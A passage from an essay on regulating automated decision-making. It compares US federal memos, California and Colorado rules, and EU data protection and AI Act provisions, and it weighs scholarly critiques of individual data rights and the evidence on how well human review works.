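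President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An online article, *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, reported that the Blueprint also disappeared from the White House website. A copy remains on the archived Biden White House site, labeled as historical material. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, from the Conference Board, a business research group, judged that the Blueprint was probably no longer in effect. The Blueprint had never been binding, so what happened to the OMB memo mattered more.

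OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced that memo in April 2025, and much of it survived. Under the new version, set out by Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, agencies must still do the following for "high-impact" AI:

- test it before deployment, and monitor it afterwards;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
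- train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to document these practices, and they must stop using systems that do not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

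The duties to notify people who had been harmed and to let them opt out disappeared, as did the words "equity" and "bias." Friedler and Selbst see a shift from individual rights toward managing risk. In pilot projects, people should still be able to opt in or out when possible. The loss of notice probably weakens the remaining option to appeal, because someone who does not know that AI contributed to a decision has less reason to question it.

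The memo preserves something like the 1973 ban on secret systems. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, much as the HEW committee wanted a yearly notice describing each record system. But the memo's definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules. It would probably not cover the Correctionetics program that barred certain prisoners from training as television repairmen, even in a federal prison, though the Blueprint would have covered it.

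A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns contracts for language models. It requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report outputs that violate the administration's principles, but this reporting process does not give the public a remedy.

### California and Colorado

States have done more to protect individual rights. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California and Colorado will have new duties when they use automated systems for important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or lending. California's regulations, issued under its consumer privacy law, are final. Colorado has a statute, but its detailed rules were still an interim draft in late October 2026.

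*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's law. The California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers insurance and essential government services.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | It replaces human decision-making | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
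| Before the decision | Detailed notice, including how to opt out | Brief notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| Afterwards | Access to how the system processed the person's data and what the business did with the output | Plain-language description within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Human alternative | An opt-out, or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions | Human review, as far as "commercially reasonable" |

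Suppose a large property company scores rental applications by computer, and a manager rejects a man after considering his score and the rest of his file. California's rules do not apply if the manager understands the score and has the authority to disregard it. A European bank can avoid Article 22 in a similar way, by keeping a human involved. In Colorado, the man would still have rights if the score affected the result.

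The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is also unusually specific about what counts as human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the computer's output. These requirements would exclude the kind of symbolic review that the Amsterdam court found at Uber.

Colorado's law replaced a more ambitious one from 2024, which never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, explains that the earlier act would have required organizations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that act in April 2026, and the governor signed the replacement in May. The new law relies mainly on notice and related individual rights. Colorado thus kept the protections that had precedents in the 1973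 practices and dropped much of the rest. The federal government had done nearly the opposite when it kept testing and monitoring but dropped notice to individuals.

Colorado's attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it, although the HEW committee had relied on such lawsuits. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. Businesses and consumer groups disagreed about the rules at a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The state had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other groups called for stronger rules.

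The Colorado statute also settles whether people can have judgments about them corrected as well as facts, which the 1973 safeguards left unclear. People can have factually wrong personal data corrected, but a company does not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the rejected tenant's file lists an eviction that never happened, he can get the entry corrected. If the file is accurate but he thinks the score is wrong, he has to ask for human review.

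## Whether individual data rights fit AI systems

Many privacy scholars think the rejected tenant's problem, an accurate file and a disputed score, is typical, and that individual rights over data are a poor way to regulate AI. Their case is that such rights work only if four things are true:

1. Whatever affects a person is in a record about that person.
2. People are able to use their rights, and do.
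3. A wrong is visible in a single case.
4. A human reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes.

No single author makes the argument in exactly this form, and the evidence against the four premises is uneven.

### Conclusions drawn from other people's data

The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that privacy law is built around two parties, a person and the organization that collects their data. Machine learning usually adds a third, because an organization can train a model on some people's data and apply it to others. Salomé Viljoen made a similar point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). In one of her examples, a company collects data about a man's tattoo, and the police use that data to infer that another man with a similar tattoo belongs to a gang. The first man could refuse to share his data but has little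 reason to, and the second man has no say because he never gave the company anything.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt thought lawmakers could repair the framework. They noted in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the EU's Court of Justice had given people little control over the conclusions others draw about them. In 2017, for instance, the court ruled that a candidate's exam answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to fix wrong answers.

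Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, roughly those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or inform important decisions despite being hard to verify. An organization would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. For example, the tenant could argue that his score should not depend on how often he has moved. But the organization would have to provide the justification even if nobody complained, so the proposal is at least as much a duty on organizations as an individual right.

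A language model also stores what it learns in billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can look a person up in them as a clerk would pull a file. Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded in July 2024 that such a model therefore contains no personal data, although its outputs may. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024 that December, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A lack of readable files is therefore not enough to exempt a model from European data protection law. Regulators must judge anonymity case by case, and they may order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully.

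### Correcting a chatbot

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. Its *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that OpenAI violated the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

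When an AI model makes a false statement about a person, there may never have been a false entry in its training data to correct. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), point out that a model invents such statements instead of copying them from bad training data. They also question whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. If a statement is not, the right to correction does not apply to it.

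In April 2024, noyb had already filed a complaint against OpenAI about a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. ChatGPT did stop repeating the murder story about Holmen, but noyb attributes this to a general update that made the chatbot search the web when someone asks about a person. No regulator had ordered the update, which applied to all users.

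The group also argues that false data may remain inside the model and that only complete retraining could assure him it was gone. This is hard to test. The Decoder, a news site, could not reproduce the false answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that without the full chat history nobody could rule out the influence of earlier prompts. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory was off and that the answer also appeared in other accounts, but it has not published evidence for the second claim.

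Even retraining might not be enough. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, distinguishes between removing information from a model's training data and preventing the model from producing certain outputs. A model can generate a statement that appears nowhere in its training data. Erasing every accurate page about Holmen might leave the model with less information about him without stopping it from generating false statements. Output filters are probably the more useful remedy for him, although they only hide the problem and may fail when someone words the question differently.

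In a case settled by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026), an AI company searched its training data for the complainant's verified email address and found no instance of it. The company promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from the account. The complainant raised no further objection. But a search for an email address would miss any page that gives only a name, and the promise did not cover models the company had already trained.

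Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a ruling. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's record of the first, shows that the Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that it did not have sole authority over the case. The complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending after two years and five months, according to noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*. Holmen's complaint also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

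### Whether people use their rights

Fred Cate argued in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006) that lawmakers had reduced the principles to notices and consent forms that people ignore. After American banks mailed privacy notices under a 1999 law, fewer than 5 percent of customers opted out of having their information shared. Cate wanted the law to forbid harmful uses of data instead of leaving people to guard against them.

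Daniel Solove added in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a diligent person could not manage their own privacy. Too many organizations hold data, and harm often comes from combining pieces of data that were innocuous when the person shared them. He extended the criticism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025). That year he and Woodrow Hartzog published *The Great Scrape*, on companies that copy data from the web in bulk, often to train AI. People can't send a request to a company if they don't know it has their data.

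Surveys suggest that a minority of people use these rights. In the European Commission's 2019 Eurobarometer, 18 percent of respondents said they had used the right of access and 8 percent the right to have a say in automated decisions. A 2024 Cisco survey of 12 countries found that 36 percent had used access rights, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Both figures rely on respondents' memory, and neither measures how many requests succeeded.

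Chatbots may make it easier to complain, but more complaints will not help much if each one takes years to resolve. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported that people were using AI to write their submissions to the Irish regulator, which asked them to be brief.

EU governments want to rely more on people opting out. Their October position on the Digital Omnibus would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a legitimate interest (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). People would keep their existing right to object, but those who have never been an AI company's customers are the least likely to know that they should use it. In its statement *AI* (2026), noyb complained that the rule would cover these people, including things they typed decades ago.

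Dutch court cases offer the best reply to Cate and Solove. Six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies in 2023 to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. Although each driver's file shows only that driver's trips, drivers who pool their files can start to work out how a platform treats all of them.

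In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues see Article 22 as a basis for this kind of collective bargaining. Platforms often deny that drivers are employees, which can leave drivers without the usual labor rights, but their data rights don't depend on employment status. A platform also cannot use its terms of service to make drivers give up the right to human intervention or the right to contest decisions. This reply works best for people who share an employer and can organize, and less well for people such as rejected loan applicants, who generally don't know one another.

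The Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal, could weaken the drivers' method. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a malpractice claim could demand them without giving a reason. The proposal would let a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the controller would need to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those of the drivers. Turki reports that the study concluded workers might have to make narrower requests, fight refusals or hire lawyers to get the same information.

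The May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) appears to drop the purpose test and requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is better for drivers. However, the draft's examples of abuse include using a right with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer facing a lawsuit would probably cite that phrase. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the final wording is some way off.

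### A disparity that no single file shows

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for loans. A model wrongly rejects 5 percent of applicants in group A and 15 percent in group B. Every file is accurate, and 2 percent of rejected applicants contest the decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 450 | 150 |
| Contest the refusal | 9 | 3 |

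The lender receives 12 complaints, nine from group A and three from group B. An alert reviewer might notice that group B makes up a tenth of applicants but a quarter of complaints. This is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because even if the model treated both groups equally, three or more of 12 complaints would come from group B about 11 percent of the time. Even if all 12 people win, 588 others remain wrongly refused.

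An auditor would quickly see the problem in a random sample of 500 qualified applicants from each group. She would expect about 25 wrongful refusals in group A and 75 in group B, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a similar case in American health care. A program chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The cost data were correct, and patients could not have found the bias by reading their own records.

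Defenders of individual rights can answer that one person's case sometimes brings a whole system under scrutiny. Derek Mobley, who had been turned down for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software screens applicants. In May 2025 a federal court in California let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. But rights of access and correction would not have been enough. Mobley relied on discrimination law, which the 2022 Blueprint treated as a separate protection from data privacy, and on a procedure for combining claims.

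Auditors can also lack the data they need. A lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may not know who was qualified. It may also lack data on race or disability, partly because privacy law discourages collecting them. The individual-rights framework can therefore hinder audits. Still, the critics' case is strongest here, because better notices and faster complaints would not reveal the disparity.

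### Review by a human

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies require, and that the promise of oversight gives agencies an excuse to adopt bad algorithms.

Newer experiments support him. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated by gender or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

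Kyra Wilson and colleagues ran a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people for *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Participants who used no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. The decisions were simulated. People might take more care with real applicants, though they would also be busier.

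*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, provides some evidence on the other side. It studied staff who screened reports of child abuse in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made their software display wrong risk scores for some families, and the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. But they could check the scores against other information about each family, which a loan officer who sees only a score cannot do.

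Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, propose making human review an organization's duty rather than something people must request. The GDPR already requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Lazcoz and de Hert would also have controllers assess the risks before introducing a system and throughout its use, and show that their reviewers make a difference. A bank might show this by adding files with known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. They also called Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right", which seems too harsh after *SCHUFA* and the Uber fine.

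The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, goes further for drivers and couriers. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and platforms may not punish reviewers for overriding automated decisions. Protecting reviewers matters because the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

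### Rights, regulation or both

Hartzog would keep the Fair Information Practices and add rules for how companies design products to influence people. He argued in *The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices* (2017) that the practices give regulators around the world a common language, and that abandoning it would be harmful. But they concern how organizations handle data and offer little guidance on product design. His proposal is sensible but incomplete, because the loan disparity calls for a duty to test the model's results, which is not mainly a question of product design.

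In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski proposes combining individual rights with regulation of whole systems. Audits and impact assessments can find errors that no individual could. Individual rights treat people as owed reasons, and give outsiders a way to check on regulators and companies that have grown too close. Her approach fits the evidence best. An audit would have caught the disparity in the loan example but would not have given any of the 600 applicants a hearing.

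Regulators have changed AI products without waiting for individual cases to finish. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks of a temporary Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks. The Irish regulator got Meta to pause its AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and got X to permanently stop such training for its Grok chatbot. Formal penalties have been less successful. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which Cross-Border Data Forum calls the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT. The court had not yet published its reasons, and an appeal was possible.

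The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems directly. It bans a few uses and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. National authorities enforce these duties, which is closer to the central regulator that the HEW committee rejected than to the lawsuits it preferred. However, most developers of high-risk systems may certify their own compliance, so enforcement depends heavily on how often authorities check.

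Article 86 of the Act adds an individual right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, but the system need not have made it alone. The woman refused a loan could therefore use Article 86 even if a loan officer had genuinely considered her file, which would fill a gap in the GDPR. But the article would entitle her only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

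Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation depends on a system counting as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then.
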